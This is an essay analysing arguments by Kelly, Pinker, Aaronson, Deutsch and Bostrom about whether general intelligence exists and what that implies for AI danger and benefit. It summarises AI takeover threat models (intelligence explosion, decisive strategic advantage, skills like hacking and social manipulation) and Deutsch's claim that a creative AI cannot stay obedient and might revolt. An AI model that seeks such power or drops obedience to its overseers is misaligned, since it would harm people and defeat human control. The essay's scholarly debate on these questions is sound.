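# The Denial of General Intelligence in Arguments about AI Danger and AI Benefit

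## What is being denied and what is being promised

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds people in most of the abilities that matter for acting in the world. Several companies are trying to build one or the other and expect large gains for science, medicine and the economy. Some researchers, including a number at those companies, fear that such a system could escape human control and overpower humanity.

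Some critics of this fear think that the machine is a long way off, or that engineers will be able to control it. Others, more radically, reject the concept of general intelligence. They argue that intelligence is a collection of different abilities rather than a single quantity, so no machine can have enough of it to overpower anybody. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) wrote in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued along similar lines.

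Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. The Reuters report *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* describes its stated mission as building a superintelligence that is smarter than humans and aligned with human interests. In early 2025 the company had no revenue, but Fortune (2025) reported that it was raising more than $1 billion from investors at a valuation of over $30 billion, up from $5 billion the previous September.

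If Kelly's phrase is meaningless in a warning, it seems meaningless in a pitch to investors too. Whether this follows depends on what "general intelligence" refers to, and people use the term for at least five different things.

### Five meanings of general intelligence

In psychology, general intelligence usually means *g*, the statistical factor that summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is a multiple of that person's *g* plus a remainder peculiar to the test:

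score of person *i* on test *j* = λ<sub>j</sub> · *g*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

The multiplier λ<sub>j</sub>, or loading, measures how closely the test tracks *g*. If the scores are in standard units and the remainders are uncorrelated with *g* and with each other, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. So *g* describes how scores vary together across a population. It doesn't establish whether a single mechanism in the brain produces the pattern, and it isn't a measure of how many things a person can do. If everyone in a population were equally good at everything, scores would not vary and there would be no *g* to find, even though every member would be extremely versatile.

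A single ranking of all minds is a much bigger claim. It requires intelligence to be a scalar, a quantity that one number can express, so that of any two minds, such as a parrot's and an octopus's, either one ranks higher or they are equal. Suppose that one AI system scores 90 in chemistry and 40 in law, and another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights they tie at 65, but a slight change in the weights puts one or the other ahead, and the scores don't determine which weights to use. A person can reject a universal ranking for this reason and still accept *g*, which orders people on tests designed for people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophical paper, argues against the idea that AI moves along one line from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence. It describes AI as uneven in ability, superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others,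 with surprising errors even where it is strong. Such a system could still be useful, or harmful, in many fields.

Universal intelligence, the ability to do well on every possible problem, is out of reach for any finite system, and a small game is enough to show it. Let a program with fixed rules guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. An opponent who knows the rules works out each guess in advance and writes down the other digit. The program is wrong every time, however clever its rules. A doctor, though, has no need to win that game, and neither has a machine that does a doctor's work. (The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same name in 2007 for something milder, a score that adds up an agent's success over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. An agent can score well on it and still fail in many of them.)

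Most of the current argument about AI concerns breadth, the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of tasks. A ten-year-old who can read a map, settle a quarrel and pick up a new card game has more breadth than a champion chess program that can do none of these. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects nineteen accounts of AGI and related ideas, several of which treat breadth with some care. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a set threshold, and they measure separately how well it performs each one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent fully general if it covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even a low one, so a weak system can be fully general. Neither definition requires ranking all minds. Breadth is still ambiguous, and Blili-Hamelin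 and colleagues found eight notions of generality in machine learning alone. For instance, a system may count as general because it already performs many tasks, or because engineers could train it for any task.

The last meaning is an economic threshold. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that human-level AI would have to be able to do most of the tasks people are paid to do, and OpenAI's public definition of AGI also refers to economically valuable work. Press reports in December 2024 said that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft would count AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A narrow product could pass that test if enough people bought it, while a very broad system could fail because it costs too much to run.

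### Whether AGI is a useful goal

Because the term has so many meanings, some researchers would rather drop it as an aim. Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors decline to add another definition. They argue that a shared word gives a false impression of agreement, and that vague concepts lead to claims no experiment could refute. They also argue that definitions that look technical carry values. Legg and Hutter's universal measure is one of their examples, because deciding which abilities deserve a high score partly means deciding what is worth doing. They use the term "generality debt" for builders' habit of relying on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They also object to who sets the goal, since few institutions outside the large companies can afford the computing power that AGI research needs. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen with the help of more disciplines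 and of the people the technology affects.

The obvious answer is to define AGI better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with a set of levels modelled on those for self-driving cars, each with its own risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work might ease the problems they describe, but they think it would not go far enough. This is partly because AGI attracts people by offering a single vision for the whole field, which they think conflicts with pursuing many different goals. It is also partly because, in their view, the term now has so much cultural weight that interested parties can project utopias or catastrophes onto it when they want power or resources.

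Their evidence consists mostly of examples, and several of the faults, such as pursuing top benchmark scores for their own sake, are common in machine learning unrelated to AGI. They do not compare research that aims at AGI with research that does not. Their case for saying exactly what one means is therefore stronger than their case for giving up the goal. The dispute also does not settle what machines can do, since a researcher may think AGI is a poor aim and still think that a very broad system is possible, or dangerous.

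In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that intelligence is meaningless until someone specifies a domain of thought and action. He called any argument that machines may or may not surpass us in general intelligence "ill-framed and therefore sterile".

### The claim under attack

The fear the critics have in mind goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided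 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition compares machine and human one activity at a time and contains no scale of intelligence. The intelligence explosion is a further claim, which requires each improvement to make the next one possible, and quickly. Good said little about how fast this would happen, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

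People who quote this passage tend to leave out the proviso about docility. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that they also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good wanted better thinking to solve the problems of the Cold War years. By 1998 he feared the same machine, and wrote in a biographical note for an award that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

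Critics still often argue against Good's passage. The AI researcher François Chollet quotes it at the start of *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He also cites a 2015 email survey of AI researchers in which 29% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was likely or highly likely, and another 21% considered it a serious possibility.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how greater intelligence becomes power. People have weaker muscles than gorillas but cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. A machine that surpassed people in general intelligence might put them in the same position. It would have what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage* if its lead in technology and other resources were large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall,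 2017) lays out the argument in steps: machine intelligence is easy to improve, so a system that works on itself undergoes an intelligence explosion, gains a decisive strategic advantage, and uses it to determine humanity's future.

For the explosion Bostrom offers a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Once the system does most of the design work itself, that effort grows with its intelligence. If the effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that would let anyone quantify it, and an equation for its rate of change works only if intelligence is a quantity. Someone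 who denies that intelligence is a scalar can therefore object to this equation specifically.

The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's account of the step from intelligence to domination. AI systems might have very different skill profiles, and Bostrom lists separate abilities that would help one take control, including strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technology research. A system strong in AI research might also build the skills it lacked.

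The holder of a decisive advantage could also be a state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) draws on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. The leading country would presumably consider this a benefit. A catastrophe does not require a decisive advantage, however, since an AI could destroy civilisation and itself in the same attack without ever having dominated anything.

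### The question, and two kinds of inconsistency

The critics argue that the danger requires a machine with general intelligence, that nothing can have general intelligence, and that there is therefore no such danger. An argument of the same form can be made against the promised benefit. This raises the question of whether the denial of general intelligence, if it rules out the danger, also rules out the benefit.

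Denying general intelligence undermines claims about both AI's danger and its benefits if both require general intelligence in the sense the critic denies. Suppose the danger depended on a single scale of intelligence, while curing diseases required only breadth of ability. A critic could then deny that the scale exists and still expect the cures. If both required breadth, denying breadth would undermine both claims. The benefit also has to be the one that companies promise, which is large gains across many fields from one technology. A hospital that reads scans with one program and schedules operations with another benefits from AI without any general intelligence.

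People who notice this tension tend to call it inconsistency. A person is inconsistent if they hold claims that cannot all be true, at the same time and using the words in the same sense. Good's two statements about survival and extinction don't meet this definition, because he changed his mind in the thirty-three years between them. The disagreement between Kelly and Sutskever isn't an inconsistency either, and Kelly doubts the promised cure-all as well as the takeover.

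A company can be treated as a single speaker when it puts its name to a document. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, Anthropic says it believes AI will greatly speed up biology and medicine and potentially cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Turner (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. These claims are compatible, since the same technology can both cure diseases and cause catastrophes. A company would contradict itself on this subject only if it dismissed the danger on the ground that general intelligence is impossible while selling the benefits of general intelligence in the same sense.

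A public debate can go wrong even when everybody in it is consistent. Imagine three commentators and three questions:

| | Can a machine have general intelligence? | If it can, is there a grave danger? | Is there a grave danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cora | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Ana, Ben and Cora each hold a coherent view, and it would be unfair to attribute Cora's premises to Ben. But a public that adopted the majority view on each question would be inconsistent. It would believe that such a machine is possible, that its possibility would mean grave danger, and that there is no grave danger. Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma.

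Governments are more open to the charge of inconsistency than publics are, because a government has to act as one body. Suppose ministers decline to regulate AI on the grounds that general intelligence is a myth, and in the same year subsidise data centres on the grounds that AGI will transform the economy. Even if each reason came from a different adviser, and each adviser is consistent, the ministers contradict themselves by accepting both, unless "general intelligence" meant different things in the two decisions.

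## Kelly and Pinker: many kinds of intelligence, so neither takeover nor cure-all

Kelly and Pinker both deny that intelligence is a single quantity, and both doubt that AI will take over or be a cure-all. So neither rejects general intelligence only when it looks dangerous. They doubt the takeover mainly because they think intelligence comes in many kinds, but they doubt the cure-all mainly because experiments are slow. Someone who thought intelligence was a single quantity could accept that second argument too.

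### Kelly's five counter-claims

Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, published his essay *The AI Cargo Cult* there on 25 April 2017 and also posted it on his blog, The Technium. He lists five assumptions behind the expectation that a superhuman AI will soon arrive and take over. He thinks no evidence supports any of them, and he answers them with five "heresies".

| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
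|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | People don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the copying of human thought into other materials |
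| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly complains that most technical people graph intelligence as Bostrom does, on a single scale like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius much louder and a future machine louder still. He compares this with the old ladder of nature that ran from fish up to people. The biologist David Hillis instead drew the tree of life as a disk, with the earliest organisms in the middle and every living species on the rim, and Kelly concludes that cockroaches and bacteria are as highly evolved as we are. He thinks intelligence has no ladder either. If it had one, we could rank the eight animals he names, including an octopus, a gorilla and a blue whale, from least to most intelligent, but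 nobody has a way to measure this. A squirrel, he says, remembers the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, though its mind is weak in other ways.

The comparison with evolution is weak. "Highly evolved" here means only that a species has a long line of ancestors, and a long ancestry doesn't make a species good at mental tasks. The example of the eight animals is a better argument. Nobody knows how to rank all minds, and perhaps no such ranking exists, but one mind could still rank above another. If it did better at every task, it would rank higher however anyone weighted the tasks and however many dimensions intelligence had.

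Kelly seems to see this, because he predicts that no single machine will do everything people do, only better. He compares this to physical strength. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no one machine beats an average person at everything. His prediction could turn out to be false, so the words in it must mean something. "Smarter than humans" has at least one clear sense, which is better than people at every mental task, and Kelly's claim is that no machine will ever fit it. But a machine could be dangerous without fitting it. It might surpass people at planning, persuasion and engineering while people remained better at other tasks.

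Kelly bases the prediction on an engineer's rule that nobody can optimise everything at once. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs passably and none very well, and he expects a "do everything" mind to lose to specialised minds in the same way. But the fear is that a general machine would outperform people, and it could do that without outperforming specialised machines. Suppose a person scores 50 in chemistry, law and engineering. Three specialised machines score 95 in one subject each, and a general machine scores 80 in all three. The general machine beats the person in every subject, even though a specialist beats it in each one. The rule is also strictest for designs of equal size and cost, and a data centre has far more space and power than a human brain. Researchers can measure how sharply real AI systems trade one ability for another, but Kelly gives no figures.

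Kelly's point about silicon starts from the theory of computation, which holds that any universal computer can run any program, given unlimited memory and time. Real machines have limited memory and time, so he argues that only something very like brain tissue could think very like a person at a person's speed. The closer engineers came to making such tissue, the cheaper it would be by comparison to make a human, which takes nine months. If he is right, copies of human minds are unlikely. But he expects minds built in silicon to think differently from us and sees this difference as their chief asset, so the cost of copying brains hardly affects what silicon minds could do.

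Kelly notes that temperature, space and speed are all finite, and asks why human intelligence might not already be at its maximum. In some dimensions it is not, since he himself calls a calculator a genius at mathematics. A limit can also be finite and still very far away, just as the finite speed of light leaves room for a car to outpace a runner.

Kelly makes a stronger argument when he asks for evidence that AI was improving exponentially in 2017. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known believer in exponential progress, told him that AI advances level by level and that each new level takes exponentially more computation. Kelly took this as nearly the opposite of an explosion, because the effort was growing exponentially and the results were not. He expects hundreds of new kinds of mind, none of them supreme, in something more like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms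 about 540 million years ago.

Kelly lists some of these kinds of mind, including a general problem-solving mind without self-awareness, and a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a still greater one. He offers them as possibilities rather than forecasts, but they are still hard to reconcile with the heresies, because someone who thinks minds have no ranking shouldn't be able to imagine a "greater" one.

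### Thinkism

Kelly's last heresy challenges the promised benefits. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". No intelligence, he argues, could work out how the human body ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the literature doesn't contain the answer. Finding it takes experiments, whose results will contradict each other and require more experiments, and a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. He says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

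A machine could simulate the experiments, but Kelly argues that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that people still have to check it against the real thing at the real thing's pace. A model of every molecule in a body would run more slowly than the body. This argument is persuasive for cells but much less so elsewhere. Astronomers' models leave out almost everything about the Moon, yet they predict eclipses centuries ahead and can be checked against past eclipses. How much a simulation can safely leave out depends on the subject, and nobody yet knows how much that is in biology.

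Kelly expects AI to accelerate discovery significantly, partly because alien minds will ask questions that no human would, but he denies that discoveries will follow within an hour, a day or a year of its arrival. He makes the same point about the intelligence explosion, since inventing a better mind also takes data and trial and error. Experiments on a program, however, run at the speed of a computer rather than a cell. The argument against thinkism is therefore the only part of the essay that applies to danger and benefit in the same way, and it doesn't depend on how many dimensions intelligence has.

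### Pinker's contraption of gadgets

Pinker set out an early version of his case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Popular Science excerpted as *We're told to fear robots*. He thinks the fear of a takeover involves two fallacies. One is confusing intelligence with motivation. People want to dominate rivals because natural selection made them that way, he argues, and that gives no reason to expect the same of a machine that engineers designed. The other is picturing intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that solves any problem if you have enough of it. Pinker calls it "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that each have the knowledge needed to pursue certain goals in certain domains. People have modules for finding food and charming mates. Computers can have some of the same modules and others that people lack, such as one for simulating the climate.

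He added that he knew of no projects to build an AGI, because the idea was commercially dubious and barely coherent. The year before, Kelly had called AGI a commonly stated goal of AI researchers, and Sutskever has since founded a company to build something even more ambitious.

In June 2022 Pinker sharpened the argument in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hosted on his blog, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He says the definition has to include the goal because the same basketball strategy is clever if you want to win and stupid if you want to throw the game. It also has to include the environment, because a strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules. He adds that no intelligence contains its own goal and that no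 physical system has complete information about its world. Pinker concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that we should expect better and better gadgets, but no AGI and no existential threat.

The premises are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, pointed out that Pinker had moved from strategies to the systems that produce them. Each strategy suits one set of rules, but one player can learn both sets, and can also drive to the game and cook dinner afterwards. People who worry about AGI are thinking of systems like the player. Pinker's definition even allows one system to be broader than another, by attaining more goals in more environments. To get from his definition to "no AGI", he also needs the empirical premise that one system can't do well across a wide range of goals and environments.

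### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, and instead gave the example of a machine that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, the machine would discover special relativity within hours. Einstein needed another ten years to reach general relativity, and the machine would need less than four days. In one year, it would do the thinking that Einstein would have done in a thousand years at his peak.

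The only premise is that thinking is a kind of computation. If it is, then a machine that simulated Einstein's brain neuron by neuron would think as he did, and engineers could in principle run it faster. Aaronson then adds a sped-up John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Steven Pinker, with thousands of copies of each. He thinks these minds would soon dominate the world's intellectual life, and that anyone would call them superintelligent. He didn't expect engineers to build AI this way. He wanted to show that superintelligence poses an engineering question and not a philosophical one. (He was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety.)

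The example also avoids the objection that intelligence has many dimensions. It compares Einstein with a faster Einstein who has the same abilities in the same proportions, so nobody has to weigh physics against literature. And the crowd of copies is a collection of very different minds, much like the one Kelly predicts.

Pinker replied that AI in 2022 was not heading in that direction, because nobody was reconstructing Einstein's brain. He also denied that speed would turn brilliance into an all-purpose power. He wrote that Einstein's own brilliance did not extend to many areas. Einstein was wrong about quantum physics and thought that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Pinker argued that not everyone would consider a machine superintelligent for producing such advice in seconds.

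Pinker then argued that a constant increase in speed achieves little in a search that grows exponentially. If the number of possible theories doubles with each extra bit of complexity, a thousandfold increase in speed adds about ten bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. A searcher who could try every theory up to 100 bits long could now try every theory up to 110. Success depends on looking in the right tiny region, which requires better judgement as well as speed. Accelerators and clinical trials also deliver their data at a rate "set by the world". He concluded that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by the same factor.

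Aaronson called the point about searching a "switcheroo". Einstein found relativity through a talent for shortcuts, not by trying every theory. The simulated Einstein has the same talent by assumption, and the speedup is added to it. To keep the objection, Pinker would have to hold that Einstein, with a thousand years at his peak and all of modern knowledge, would have achieved little more than he did, which Aaronson thought was a radical position.

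Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who shared Pinker's doubts about language models, was less sure that speeding up Einstein would be radical. He suggested that a sped-up version of a stubborn, mediocre physicist of 1910 would produce thousands of mediocre papers. A sped-up Einstein might produce his great papers in a week, but nobody can be confident about what he would do after that. Einstein's actual career gives this some support, since he spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory that never worked. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, argued from the history of physics that a shortage of thought sometimes delayed progress. By his estimate, physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity in 1862 but took 43 years to find the theory.

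Pinker is right that the time experiments take limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for results, even infinitely fast thinking can only double its speed. But "less than a thousandfold" covers everything from no gain to a gain of several hundredfold, and he gave no reason to expect the low end of that range.

### The factor g, superpowers and the general-purpose computer

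Pinker has long defended *g*, the general factor in people's test scores. The writer Sarah Constantin then reasonably asked why, if *g* is real, it shouldn't extend beyond the smartest human. A month after the first exchange, Aaronson published Pinker's answer in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*

Pinker accepts *g* as a description of differences among people, but thinks it is completely irrelevant to AI. He compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines also tend to have better suspension and sound systems, so an overall score makes sense. But the score doesn't explain how an engine works, and no engineer could build a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. A good memory for strings of digits predicts other abilities in people but not in machines, because a few lines of code can recall more digits than any human and do nothing else. If superintelligence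 meant very high scores on parts of an IQ test, Pinker wrote, it would have been here since the 1970s.

This is a good argument against anybody who forecasts AI by extending the IQ scale, but a weak one against forecasts of how broad AI's abilities will be, since *g* doesn't measure breadth even in people.

Pinker also compared superintelligence to comic-book superpowers. He thinks both are bundles of abilities that exist only because somebody imagined them. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight plus great strength plus X-ray vision, and anyone would recognise Superman on meeting him, but no single physiology underlies all these powers. Steroids make people stronger without bringing them closer to flight. Machines can fly and see X-rays, but they use a different technology for each.

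Aaronson noticed that Pinker had changed his claim. In June Pinker had called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. Now he granted that one could define and recognise superintelligence, and denied only that it was physically possible. Aaronson thought biology counted against this denial. The width of the birth canal and the body's supply of energy limited the size of the human brain, and evolution never selected it for skill at algebraic number theory, so it would be a strange coincidence if such a brain had come close to the physical limit. This is also an answer to Kelly, who had asked why people could not already be at the maximum.

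Pinker replied that superintelligence corresponds to "no single actual phenomenon in the world". Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears the general-purpose computer described as a machine for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks what benefit there could possibly be in combining such different abilities, as if one superpower could explain them all.

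Pinker's counter-example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s. We still have none because they would be very hard to make and hardly worth having. He added that even one human skill, such as driving, can be terribly difficult to automate, so automating "everything" would be many times harder. Aaronson replied that a sceptic could have given the same warning about the computer. It would have been sound practical advice to engineers at the start of a century's work, but it wouldn't have shown that the idea of a computer was incoherent.

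Aaronson's example of the sceptic is his best reply to the superpower comparison, because a computer is one mechanism that underlies a long list of unrelated abilities. Still, it needs a separate program for each ability, so Pinker could say that the programs are the gadgets and that only the computer itself is general.

### Deutsch on universality

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, asked Pinker almost exactly this question in late 2023, in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch starts from the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It can compute anything that a physical object can compute. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does, and AGI must be possible.

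Pinker accepted this in theory. In practice, he said, a machine that can talk, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby has to acquire the knowledge for each task, and no company will make one just by building a universal computer. Deutsch agreed that knowledge is the main thing missing. Deutsch's proof therefore shows that the program exists, but not how hard it is to find.

Pinker and Deutsch disagreed about whether anybody would want a general-purpose machine. Pinker asked why one machine should both fly people across the Atlantic and do brain surgery, when specialisation is so much more efficient, and whether anyone still hoped that ChatGPT would learn to drive. Deutsch replied with the example of his washing machine. Fifty years earlier, engineers built a special circuit for each model, and it could do nothing else. Then general-purpose chips became so cheap that programming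 one cost less than building a special circuit. Pinker objected that nobody would play video games on a washing machine's chip, and that modern games need a graphics processor. Deutsch conceded that some hardware will always be special. But the graphics processor was a poor example of specialisation, because by then it had become the standard chip for training AI models that write, translate and program.

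Deutsch's deeper argument was that nobody can know in advance what knowledge a problem will require. Someone who asked in 1900 how to produce unlimited electricity would not have guessed that the answer lay in the uranium atom, and a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. If Deutsch is right, a specialised tool will eventually get stuck on any big problem, and the largest benefits promised from AI do depend on breadth.

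Pinker replied that he could see that such a machine would need no limits on its knowledge, but asked why it should need no limits on its goals. People could set it to find a new cure without giving it any wish to walk around or be free. But a machine that can draw on any field of knowledge to reach whatever goal people set is a general intelligence in the sense of breadth. So Pinker was no longer arguing that the machine is impossible, only that people could keep it as a tool. Deutsch thought they couldn't. He argued that a creative system has to choose between conflicting lines of inquiry, so it must be able to change its values, and a system that can do that can't also be obedient. He thinks an AGI would be a person with rights, and that the most likely AI catastrophe is a slave revolt.

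Yet Deutsch, who is sure that AGI will come one day, finds a runaway superintelligence as implausible as Pinker does. He argues that a machine can't improve its own hardware without doing experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. Since Deutsch accepts general intelligence, this argument doesn't depend on denying it.

### Driving, email and legal briefs

In 2022 Pinker used four everyday tasks to show how far AI had to go. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except as a stunt. He also thought AI would need years, if not decades, to surpass people at driving.

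Pinker's remark about GPT-3 described the present rather than predicting the future, but it was soon out of date. Language models now draft email for many people. Lawyers were using them within a year, and in 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A speaker in *FP! Week In Review #41*, a 2026 newsletter, still says that businesses are only beginning to use AI in law, but that its use in writing code is well established. Pinker's reason has held up less well than his example. He thought that a program for extending text could not do these jobs because it had no way to represent anyone's intentions. Developers did have to train later models further to follow instructions, but they started from the same kind of text predictor.

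Driving turned out more as Pinker expected. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so "decades" was too cautious. But driverless taxis took much longer to arrive than their makers promised, as the speaker in the newsletter also recalls, and Waymo's came from years of engineering directed at driving. Pinker said progress would come this way, one gadget at a time. By contrast, a single system produced the email, the article and the brief, and nobody had designed it for any of them in particular.

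### What they have written since

Kelly's view has changed a lot since 2017. In The Technium's *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, from 2026, he says large language models astonished their builders by learning deduction and analogy, which nobody had programmed, from extending patterns in text. He calls their grasp of knowledge superhuman but says they still lack intuition and continuous learning, and he suspects that making them larger will bring diminishing returns. In The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence*, from August, he writes "We don't know that either" about whether intelligence has one dimension or many. He thinks it is probably "a computational quantity" and hopes scientists will find its formula. In 2017 he allowed that somebody might one day discover a universal metric, but he called "smarter than humans" meaningless because he was sure intelligence had many dimensions. If he no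 longer knows that, that argument loses its first premise.

His vocabulary has changed too. Kelly (2026) writes in *Most Improbable Agent of You* that the most reliable way we know to make AIs smarter is to make them bigger. And in a note of 31 July, which RSS Parrot's *The Technium* (2026) relayed from his blog, he called the roboticist Hans Moravec's old prediction of AGI in 2028 "correct", two years before that date. The note is weak evidence, because it is one line in a list of links and Kelly didn't say what he meant by AGI.

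Kelly (2026) still pictures many minds in *New Units of Knowledge*. He calls AI a "magic genie" for any chore, but says that each genie will have its own costs and specialities, and that no AI will ever be as smart as all AIs together. That is surely true, as it is of people. Researchers at a company that is trying to build AGI now say something similar. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents with greater abilities than any single model. They expect another intelligence explosion, a social one, and want people to learn how to govern it. They don't conclude that AGI won't arrive.

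Pinker has changed less. After the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a debate, Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander (2026) answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been dishonourable. In November, Pinker (2026) again distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. A few days later he appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The topics included two questions Pinker had been asking since 2018: whether intelligence brings a desire for power, and what "superintelligence" means.

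### Are they consistent?

Kelly easily passes the basic test. He ends his 2017 essay by comparing believers in superhuman AI to the Micronesian islanders who, after the Second World War, waited for foreign aircraft to return with more cargo. He treats the machine that will "gift us super-abundance" and the machine that will enslave us as the same myth. He still holds this view. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) quotes him as finding it "kind of silly" that people expect AI either to bring heaven on earth or to kill everyone. Kelly calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects slow, uneven improvement that creates new problems.

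In the same 2017 essay, though, Kelly forecast that AI would have more power to change the world than any earlier invention, and that by the end of the century it would "touch and remake everything in our lives". This is consistent with his denial of general intelligence, although it sounds like the general-purpose benefit he had just called a myth. He expects the change to come from hundreds of kinds of mind, none of them general, and he gives it eighty-three years, which leaves plenty of time for experiments.

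The denial is less reassuring if many specialised minds can together remake everything, because they can presumably do great harm together as well. The power loom destroyed the hand-loom weaver's living, even though no single machine of the industrial revolution was better than the weaver at everything. Bostrom's gorillas lost control of their future to a great many people with different skills, not to one person who surpassed them in every ability. Kelly's variety of minds is an argument only against the story in which a single machine outdoes everybody, and he needs other arguments to show that many specialised minds would be safe.

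Pinker also applies his view to both the dangers and the benefits of AI. He expects no "wonder stuff" that cures diseases, and said in 2022 that nobody will cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures. He does expect better vehicles, translators and protein-folding predictors, but these are separate tools, so he can look forward to them without believing in AGI.

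Another of Pinker's arguments fits badly with this. In 2018 he called it self-refuting to imagine an AI that could transmute elements and rewire brains, yet was so stupid that it turned the world into paper clips through a misunderstanding. He wrote that working out what people mean is part of intelligence. But if intelligence is a contraption of gadgets, a machine may have a superb gadget for chemistry and a poor one for understanding instructions. In the same extract he describes the AI systems of the time as idiot savants. Pinker can answer that he was accepting his opponents' premise, and that general intelligence, if it existed, would include understanding. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't rule out a machine with such uneven abilities, which is the kind we should expect if his own theory is right.

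Both men still accept some danger. Kelly calls superhuman AI a remote existential threat, worth considering as an asteroid strike is, and supports efforts to give AIs values that match ours. The comparison is doubtful, because astronomers can estimate the odds of an impact from the record of past ones. Superhuman AI has no such record, and companies are competing to build it.

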